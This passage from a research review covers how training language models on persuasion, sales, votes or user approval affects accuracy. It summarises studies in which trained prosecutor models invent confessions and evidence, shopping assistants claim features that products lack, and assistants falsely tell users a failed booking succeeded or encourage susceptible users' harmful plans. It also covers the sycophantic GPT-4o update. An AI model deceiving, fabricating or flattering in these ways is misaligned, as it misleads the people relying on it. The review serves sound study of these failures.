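*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an older study that Anthropic published in 2024, suggests the opposite. Models wrote short arguments under four prompts, and the prompt that allowed them to make up facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall. The other prompts asked for a compelling case, expert rhetoric and logical reasoning, so none of them closely matched Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt. Models that were allowed to invent facts may have included more specific facts and figures, in which case the density of claims could explain both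 results. Invention may also help more in a short written argument, which readers can't question, than in a conversation. Fabrication has also persuaded simulated jurors, though they may not react as people do.

### Will better models make fewer errors?

If errors appear because a model runs out of facts, a model that knows more should be able to make more claims before its accuracy falls. Hackenburg and colleagues' results provide some support for this. When the researchers gave a range of open models the same basic conversational training, the larger ones were reliably more accurate.

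The commercial models did not follow this pattern. In the second study, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama model. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older. Differences in how commercial developers train their models seem to have mattered more than size. All these models are now old, and their successors may well know more, but a developer who rewards persuasion could cancel the gain in accuracy by pushing the model to make even more claims.

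### Telling models to be truthful

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do.

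Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This is smaller than most effects in the British studies, perhaps because people hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about individual policies.

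Facts and evidence, including arguments about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personal qualities, according to a press summary by Nature Asia (2025). This agrees with the British finding that information worked best. However, the models' factual claims were not always accurate, and in all three countries the models that supported right-wing candidates made a larger number of inaccurate claims.

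Lin and colleagues had explicitly told their models to be truthful. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute the errors to imbalances in what the models "know". If they are right, two campaigns could give the same model the same instructions, and one would spread more false claims without either intending to.

Instructions about truthfulness seem to have had a limited effect on accuracy in both sets of experiments. Lin and colleagues' models made false claims even when told to be truthful, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the larger Llama model made only slightly more false claims when told to lie. An instruction can change what a model tries to do, but it can't give it facts it lacks. Asking for many facts had a much bigger effect on accuracy, at least for the newer commercial models.

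### From conversations to written texts

These accuracy results come from conversations, whereas advertisements and campaign leaflets are usually single texts. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested 200-word messages. A message from GPT-4o moved support by 6.1 points and one from GPT-4.5 by 6.9, while conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36 to 42% of the initial effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

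The finding that false claims have no special advantage may not apply to very short texts. In a conversation, a model can make 20 or 30 claims and respond to objections, but a lamp advertisement might have room for only two claims. The model can't make the advertisement more persuasive by adding facts, so it has to choose the two claims that work best, and an invented lifetime of 20 years may be more persuasive than anything on the product sheet.

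The setting was artificial in other ways. Participants were paid, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the model would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI in everyday life. If people leave when a model lists too many facts, a reward based on real use would favour fewer claims than one based on these experiments, and so perhaps fewer errors.

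## Training models to win over simulated buyers, voters and jurors

Hackenburg and colleagues optimized lightly for persuasion, mostly by choosing among replies a model had already written. Two other teams retrained models on the reactions of simulated audiences and then counted false claims. Training added a few misleading advertisements per thousand in one study and about five invented facts per conversation in the other.

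### Three markets and twenty characters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) traces the title to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competitions that leave everybody worse off. El and Zou fear a competition of this kind, in which whoever has the most persuasive model wins customers and the lies harm the public.

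The models wrote three kinds of text:

- sales pitches, from Amazon descriptions of electronics
- campaign statements, from biographies of candidates for the US Congress
- social media posts, from news articles

Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions asked for persuasive writing that stayed faithful to the source.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two texts about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the texts. The characters did not see the source, so they could not check either text against it.

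El and Zou compared two training methods. In the first, the model wrote two texts for each item and learned to imitate the one that most characters preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict the characters' thoughts, which might teach it why they preferred a text. The simulated audience then chose between texts from the trained models and texts from their untrained versions, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harms.

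For elections and social media, one of these harms was "disinformation", which meant any number that the source did not contain. For sales, GPT-4o looked for "misrepresentation", meaning conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. In the table, a win rate of 50% means that training made no difference:

| Harm | Model | Trained on | Win rate | Texts with the harm, before → after | Relative change |
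|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | Winners | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| | Qwen | Winners and thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama | Winners | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| | Llama | Winners and thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | Winners | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| | Qwen | Winners and thoughts | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% |
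| | Llama | Winners | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| | Llama | Winners and thoughts | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | Winners | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | +139.2% |
| | Qwen | Winners and thoughts | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| | Llama | Winners | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | −14.7% |
| | Llama | Winners and thoughts | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

The largest percentage increases come from the lowest starting rates. Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57.1%, from about 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 15, with almost no increase in sales.

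Llama's 14.0% rise amounts to about three more pitches and may not be real. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and two of the three readings were 2.54% both before and after training. The rise comes entirely from one low reading before training and one slightly high reading after it.

The clearest evidence on sales comes from a second audience, whose members El and Zou described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% when it was trained on this audience's choices and thoughts, and all the measurements taken after training were higher than any taken before. Populist language in campaign statements rose with both audiences. But with the second audience, election disinformation hardly changed on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

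Populism is an odd item on a list of harms, because populist language needn't contain anything false. El and Zou object that it oversimplifies issues and divides people. GPT-4o checked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", and already found them in about a quarter of the untrained models' statements.

By contrast, training reduced the share of Llama's social media posts with invented numbers from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%, while also making the posts more popular. So rewarding a model for winning over an audience can make it more accurate, at least by this measure.

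### The figures in the abstract

Two of the three headline comparisons in the abstract combine results from different training runs:

- A "6.3% increase in sales" accompanies a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure belongs to Llama trained on winners alone, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The second belongs to Llama trained on winners and thoughts, which gained 5.9 points.
- A 4.9% gain in votes accompanies 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain is Llama's, but both harms are Qwen's, and the Qwen model in question gained only 2.4 points.
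- A 7.5% gain in engagement accompanies 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. All three figures belong to the same Qwen model.

The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has the same pairings. Correcting them wouldn't make the results look consistently better or worse. The Llama model that gained 4.9 points in elections had 26.2% more disinformation, which is higher than the abstract's figure, and 8.5% more populism, which is lower. But the abstract is not a reliable guide to how much dishonesty accompanies a given gain. Its "increase in sales" also refers to a 56.3% win rate against the untrained model, not to actual purchases.

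### Could the false claims explain the wins?

The Llama model that won 55.9% of its sales contests gained 5.93 percentage points in win rate, while its misrepresentation rate rose by 0.32 points. If all the extra misleading pitches won, and honest pitches in their place would have won half the time, they would add 0.16 points to the win rate. The actual gain was about 37 times as large.

Even if every misleading pitch the model wrote had won automatically, including the kind it already wrote before training, the gain would be only 1.3 points. Almost all of the improvement must have come from something GPT-4o did not label as misleading, possibly clearer sentences, more enthusiasm or a better choice of selling points.

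This calculation depends on GPT-4o having caught most of the misleading pitches. Such pitches could explain the whole gain only if an extra 12% of the model's output was misleading in ways that GPT-4o missed. El and Zou checked 20 of the sales verdicts by hand and agreed with 18, but 20 is too few to show how many misleading pitches GPT-4o misses. They also asked GPT-4o about deceptive conduct in general, which is vaguer than asking whether each claim appeared in the product description.

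In one of their examples, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. The model trained on winners wrote "high-quality materials", which is puffery. The model trained on winners and thoughts wrote that the case was soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

If harmless changes produced most of the gain, a seller could probably have gotten that part without the extra misleading pitches. But sellers have little reason to remove misleading pitches that don't hurt sales, and a platform that writes a million advertisements would publish about 3,200 more misleading ones.

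On social media, the audience's preference for invented numbers can't fully explain the increase either. When a model learns to imitate the better of two drafts, a rare trait can become at most about twice as common. Qwen put invented numbers in 1.66% of its posts before training. If every post with an invented number had beaten every post without one, about 3.3% of the winners would have contained one, but the trained models reached 4.0% and 4.8%.

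Another of El and Zou's examples suggests a reason. The untrained model wrote about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, without giving casualty figures. One trained model correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured, and the other reported 80 dead. Perhaps training taught Qwen to use more numbers, and it got some of them wrong. This would resemble Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where models that made more claims also made more errors.

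Alternatively, the extra training could have made the model more careless, regardless of which drafts won. El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen drafts. That comparison would have shown how much of the harm came from the audience's preferences.

### What people preferred

El and Zou also tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. For each of 49 products, they showed participants two descriptions, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained on winners and thoughts, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks made 925 choices. They picked the trained model's description 520 times, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation.

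The p-value of 0.00016 was calculated as if all 925 choices were independent, but they came from only 38 people and 49 pairs of descriptions, so the result is less certain than the p-value implies. Still, it gives some reason to think that simulated shoppers can stand in for people in judging which of two descriptions sounds better.

The test gives almost no information about honesty. El and Zou did not check the 49 pairs for false claims or measure what participants believed afterwards. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's 49 descriptions would have been misleading, too few to show whether people reward or punish misleading descriptions. The test also covered only one of the trained models and only sales.

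OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted El and Zou's sales pitches and social media posts as training data for GPT-4o-mini but rejected the campaign statements. The company had evidently considered election persuasion but had no comparable restriction on training a model to sell.

### Prosecutors who invent evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained their models much harder in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of criminal trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and saw a fixed list of evidence for each case, while another played a juror and saw only the charge and the prosecutor's arguments. After each of three rounds, the juror stated a probability that the defendant was guilty.

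The list makes false claims fairly easy to find. If the prosecutor cites a document, witness or date that is in neither the list nor the case description, the prosecutor made it up.

Wei and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. The reward was

final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt + a small bonus for correct formatting

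A prosecutor who moved the juror from 10% to 60% would therefore earn 0.5 plus the bonus. The prosecutor had instructions to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty. Training lasted 100 reinforcement learning steps.

Some prosecutors trained against a neutral juror, who started out 50% sure of guilt, and others against a "stubborn" one, who started at 10% and wanted "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence". Against the stubborn juror, training raised the smaller model's average effect on belief from 0.49 to 0.86 and the larger model's from 0.37 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.9. The trained prosecutors left this juror about 96% sure of guilt on average.

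Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. Prosecutors trained against a neutral juror made at least one fabrication in 73% of test conversations, and those trained against a stubborn juror did so in nearly all of them. Other tactics also became more common, including distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe.

In one case, two men had allegedly stolen a sailor's bag of clothes. The smaller model, acting as prosecutor, began with evidence from the list, some of it distorted, and the juror's belief in their guilt rose to 45%. The juror explained that there was no confession and no eyewitness to the theft. In the second round, the model produced a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, though such video could not have existed because the latest trials in this collection took place in 1913.

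The evidence list was the same before and after training, so the additional persuasion came from how the prosecutor used the list and what it made up. This prosecutor could lie, unlike the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, but the juror was instructed that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". A juror who accepts that has to take even an invented confession seriously.

The stubborn juror's scepticism made matters worse because the juror had high standards but no way to check anything. When it explained what was missing, the prosecutor learned what to invent. Similarly, a shopper who demands proof that a lamp will last could teach a model that writes advertisements to invent a certificate, if the shopper accepts any certificate the model describes.

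### Which arguments moved the juror

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations to find out what the reward favoured. In these conversations, the two models argued the 100 test cases under various instructions, some of which limited the model to one named strategy. A language model then marked which of 42 strategies each conversation contained. Wei and colleagues considered 31 of these strategies legitimate and 11 misaligned.

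They compared the juror's final belief in conversations with and without each strategy. They first subtracted the average effects of the case, the model and the instructions, because strong cases are easier to win whatever the prosecutor says and some instructions work better than others.

The strategies most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief included distorting real evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe. Several honest strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with larger changes, so a model could have earned more reward by reasoning better. But the reward did not distinguish a good argument from a forged confession, so training could favour whichever was easier to learn.

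These are correlations, and the conversations with invented evidence may have been persuasive for other reasons. A more direct test would be to remove the invented evidence from a transcript and ask the juror again.

The strategies also don't divide clearly into honest and dishonest ones. The legitimate list includes time pressure, claims of scarcity and appeals to what the listener already believes, some of which El-Sayed and colleagues would call manipulative. On the other list, "belief coercion" can be just a statement that the evidence puts the probability of guilt above 90%. A human juror might ignore that statement, but a language model about to write down a probability may be influenced by the number, in which case training would be exploiting a quirk of the simulated juror.

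Hackenburg and colleagues got a different result for invented evidence when they tested people, who were no more persuaded when a model was told to invent it. The audience may explain the difference, since nobody told their British participants that everything the model said was true. The kind of lies may also explain it, since here they went as far as forged confessions.

### Lying or failing to notice

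A model that makes an invented claim may be lying, or it may mistake the claim for something on the list. Wei and colleagues tried to determine which was happening. For each model, they collected 100 invented claims from before training, 100 from halfway through and 100 from the end. They then asked the versions from those three stages whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

They asked the model about the claim in two ways. In the first, the model saw the case and the evidence list and judged the claim outside the argument. In the second, it saw the conversation up to the moment before the false claim, and the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer. If the model recognises that a claim is false but presents it to the juror anyway, that looks like deception. If it accepts the claim as true, it may not have noticed that the claim was invented.

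There were three main results:

- Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that the inventions had become more blatant.
- Versions from later in training were worse at recognising the same claims.
- The models made more mistakes in the middle of an argument than outside it.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the inventions came partly from deception and partly from failures to notice that the claims were made up. The failures to notice are more surprising because the reward did not involve judging claims. Training a model to assert things may have weakened its ability to check them.

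The test can't reliably show whether a model knew a claim was false when it wrote it. A model that recognises the claim as false when asked may not have considered the question while writing. A model that calls the claim true in the middle of the trial may still be playing the prosecutor, which would make the answer another lie. The forged confession is equally false to a reader either way, but the distinction matters to a developer because telling a model not to lie won't help if it doesn't know that it is lying.

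### Selling houses and giving nutrition advice

Wei and colleagues also tested the trained prosecutors on two tasks from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using facts about five features such as a garage and a basement. In the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to adopt habits that improve their energy, using claims known to be true, such as that exercise boosts energy, or false, such as that herbal tea does.

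Both models made up substantially more claims than before, although they had not trained on either task. The larger model's count more than doubled. The tendency to invent evidence in a criminal court had therefore carried over to a house sale.

In both tasks, the model had someone to persuade. The house task had 211 versions, but the nutrition task had only 28, all drawn from the same five facts, so the nutrition results are weaker evidence.

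### When a model plays the audience

El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the audience and GPT-4o to look for harms. Wei and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as both the juror and the judge that looked for harms.

The model's double role as juror and judge is a bigger problem for the correlations than for the count of fabrications. As judge, the model had the evidence list, which it did not have as juror, and noticing that the list contains no surveillance video takes little judgement. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts as judge on 30 conversations, but those conversations came from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies, so nobody had checked its verdicts on the prosecutors that invented the most. The double role could distort the correlations because a model that finds a phrase convincing as a juror may also be quick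 to label it as a particular strategy.

It is less clear whether people would reward the same inventions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) shows that a lie's success depends heavily on the audience's trust. In this benchmark, a customer-service model confirms that it knows what a customer is owed, such as a refund, and then has an incentive to deny it. A simulated customer can look up the policy but does so less often when it trusts the company's model. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, lies succeeded about 18% of the time with a distrustful customer and 58% with a trusting one. Wei and colleagues' juror was an extreme case because it was told to trust the evidence and had nothing to look up.

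The same benchmark provides some evidence that commercial rewards don't always teach models to lie. Light additional training towards outcomes the company preferred did not raise the rate of lying by more than chance could explain, while training for honesty lowered it. Before any such training, and given only the incentive, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the conversations. El and Zou's main models and Wei and colleagues' prosecutors were much smaller, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models might respond differently to the same reward.

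A model can also learn to persuade a simulated audience without becoming more aggressive. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to change a simulated listener's opinion on controversial topics. They gave it predictions of the listener's objections and how strongly the listener held them. Compared with the untrained model, it made more concessions, answered more objections in advance and relied less on emotional rhetoric. Han and colleagues did not measure whether its claims were true.

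Their results also show that a model can learn the tastes of a particular audience. A version of Qwen trained without the predictions became more persuasive to the listener it had trained with. On one set of topics, for instance, its average effect rose from 5.7 to 12.9 points. With a different listener, Microsoft's Phi-4, the effect on the same topics fell from 23.2 to 16.8. A similarly trained Llama model did improve with Phi-4, so this doesn't always happen. But if training can fail to carry over from one language model to another, some of the tactics a model learns, honest or dishonest, may not work on people.

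Experiments with real customers would be more conclusive, but the available example is weak, since it is a vendor's own trial on 100 websites. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that the company's sales model outsold a general-purpose model while making fewer unsupported claims. The sales model's training had included examples of avoiding such claims.

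## Training assistants on user approval

An approval reward trains an assistant on users' satisfaction. Users usually give their verdict at the end of a conversation, before they have tried the product or acted on the advice, when good news is pleasant whether or not it is true. Approval still seems like a better training signal for an assistant than sales or votes, because people who ask for advice expect help with a decision of their own, whereas people who read an advertisement know that somebody wants their money.

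### A shopping assistant with private information

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training on user approval affects a shopping assistant. The customer sees three products with their prices and asks about a feature, such as whether any of the vacuum cleaners has a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The assistant also has a table, hidden from the customer, that lists eight features of each product. Some entries are "not specified".

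The assistants came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group. They were trained on feedback from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than people. The larger model played a customer who talked to the assistant and chose a product or decided to buy nothing. It then picked the better of two such conversations without finding out whether the product had the feature. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, small open models from 2023 and 2024 that are far behind current ones.

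For the test, Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The cheapest product had the feature that the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. The cheapest product is the tempting one to recommend, because nothing pleases a customer more than getting the feature at the lowest price. The table shows how often the assistant said that this product had the feature, before and after training:

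| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

After training, both models answered yes most of the time, whatever the table contained. In one example, a customer asked which microwave ovens had a quick-start button. The untrained Llama-3-8b named two and described the information about the cheapest as unclear. The trained version listed all three as having the button and recommended the cheapest.

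Satisfaction rose at the same time. More than 80% of the trained model's replies got the top rating, a 48% increase according to Liang and colleagues. The simulated customer couldn't tell an honest yes from an invented one, so training rewarded both. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of result when a judge sees only some of the facts.

Real people also missed the problem at first. In an experiment for *RLHS*, 100 participants shopped with a version of Llama-3-8b trained on immediate approval. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding, but 2.65 once buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and 64% regretted their decision. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision, giving 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The average was −0.16, which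 is worse than the score for buying nothing.

Their first ratings did not reflect this. Another 100 people used a model trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome and rated it almost the same, at 3.69. The experiment used prewritten replies and only ten scenarios, but it suggests that immediate approval can fail to distinguish a helpful assistant from a harmful one.

### Did training change what the model believed?

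An assistant that promises a missing feature may have lost track of the facts, or it may have the facts and ignore them. The "bullshit" in the paper's title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech produced without regard for its truth. Liang and colleagues measure this indifference with a Bullshit Index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a product has a feature and whether the model tells the customer that it does. The researchers estimated this belief by asking the model directly whether the product had the feature and recording the probability it assigned to answering yes.

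Suppose a model gives two lamps a 90% chance of having a dimmer and two others a 10% chance. If it answers yes for the likely pair and no for the other, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it answers yes for one lamp from each pair, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it answers yes for both likely lamps and one of the unlikely ones, the index is 0.42. A low index doesn't mean that a model is honest, because a model that consistently lies, answering yes exactly when the answer is probably no, has an r of −1 and so also an index of 0.

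Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). This increase alone can't show that the model's beliefs were still accurate, because scrambled beliefs would also weaken the correlation. Better evidence is that, after training, the model claimed the feature much more often for products it rated unlikely to have it. Liang and colleagues conclude that training reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true.

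One reason for caution is that the question about belief had no "don't know" option, although the model had no information in a third of the scenarios. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that the probability of a one-word answer may not reflect how uncertain a model is. The trained prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' experiments did become worse at recognising invented evidence, so other kinds of training may damage a model's judgement as well as its honesty.

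The index can also be misleading when beliefs hardly vary. Liang and colleagues report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o in scenarios where the model knew about a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risks, and could choose whether to disclose it. A model that has just read about a drawback presumably believes it exists every time. With so little variation in belief, even a fairly honest model could show almost no correlation.

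### True statements that mislead

Liang and colleagues also used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to check the replies for four kinds of bullshit: paltering, unsupported claims, empty rhetoric, and weasel words such as "many experts say". They checked replies to the shopping scenarios and to two benchmarks not used in training. One, BullshitEval, contains 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant recommends something or gives expert advice. The other, the Political Neutrality set, covers political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories.

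The table gives the reported increases after training. The last column shows how well people agreed when they looked for the same things, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Kind | Shopping | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% | 0.11 |
| Unsupported claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 0.18 |
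| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% | 0.18 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 0.03 |

Paltering rose the most in the shopping scenarios. One customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The untrained Llama-3-8b correctly recommended one for $302. The trained version recommended one for $268 as "the cheapest option that may meet your requirement" and praised its value and bagless design. It didn't mention that the table had no information about that model's filter.

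Replies like this were associated with worse purchases. On the scale from −1 to 1, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after it, holding the other three kinds constant. A loss of 0.89 is almost the difference between buying nothing and buying the wrong product. For unsupported claims, the loss hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. The simulated customer apparently made these decisions. Some of the loss may come from the situation instead of the wording, because an assistant has most reason to palter when the cheapest product is unsuitable, and customers are more likely to choose badly then anyway.

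The low agreement among people is a more serious problem. For each kind of bullshit, ten people judged each of 30 replies from BullshitEval, with 1,200 participants in all. The verdicts of o3-mini matched the majority's on 90% of replies for unsupported claims, but only 70% for paltering. Participants saw the conversation without the assistant's private information, so they had little chance of noticing what a reply left out. When at least 80% of them agreed, o3-mini always agreed with them.

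The figures for unsupported claims are therefore more reliable than those for paltering. The rise from 20.9% to 84.5% doesn't depend on these labels, because the model that checked those replies only had to identify what the assistant had said about one feature.

A conflict of interest can have a similar effect without training. When Liang and colleagues instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve both a user and an institution with its own commercial interests, unsupported claims on BullshitEval rose by 26.7%. A company that puts an assistant in its shop creates this conflict through its instructions, and an approval reward could add to it.

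### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

The shoppers had no way to check the assistant's claims. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators who could check but had little time. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Reward models based on human judgements scored the answers. The reward for programs depended on passing two easy tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

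People then judged answers to 250 questions and 250 programming problems, some written before training and some after. The 35 people who judged answers to the questions could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose a great deal:

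| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The untrained models had also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for their wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

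In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later gave a less alarming explanation. They examined the code and found that training cut each passage off after 482 tokens (pieces of words), though the average passage had about 5,000. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on whether they sounded right.

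Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or other details. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

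The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which a developer would normally give both models the relevant text. It is better evidence about training in which the judge cannot see the facts, such as comparing lamp advertisements without the product sheet. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They are more worried about feedback from users than from hired annotators, because user feedback has already caused problems in a real product.

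### Users who are easier to fool

Another weakness of user feedback is that the model may know something about the person giving it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the model learned to encourage them.

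Many real users would not reward such encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users susceptible. These users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested they made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users but still gave the others appropriate advice.

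The sensible majority did not outvote the rest, because this training makes high-scoring replies more likely in the context where they scored highly. If the model can tell two kinds of user apart, ratings from one kind don't protect the other. Similarly, a model that wrote personalised lamp advertisements could learn to invent a 20-year lifetime only for readers who would believe it. An accuracy check on a random sample of its advertisements might find almost nothing wrong.

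Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about success and tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

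Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. But Williams and colleagues had instructed the simulated susceptible users to reward harm. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find such users. It did not measure how many real users would reward harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a ChatGPT update tested the effect of such feedback on real users. OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

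OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

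The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI gives no test that separates the effects of the changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

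OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations mostly looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were not specifically testing for sycophancy, and no evaluation before launch measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

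The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The update had added the same kind of ratings to the training, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval. Detecting sycophancy requires a different measurement, such as whether the model praises the same poem more when the user claims to have written it.

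After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, let problems such as deception and hallucination block a launch, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its two accounts cover flattery and agreement, but not whether the updated model also made more unsupported claims.

### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

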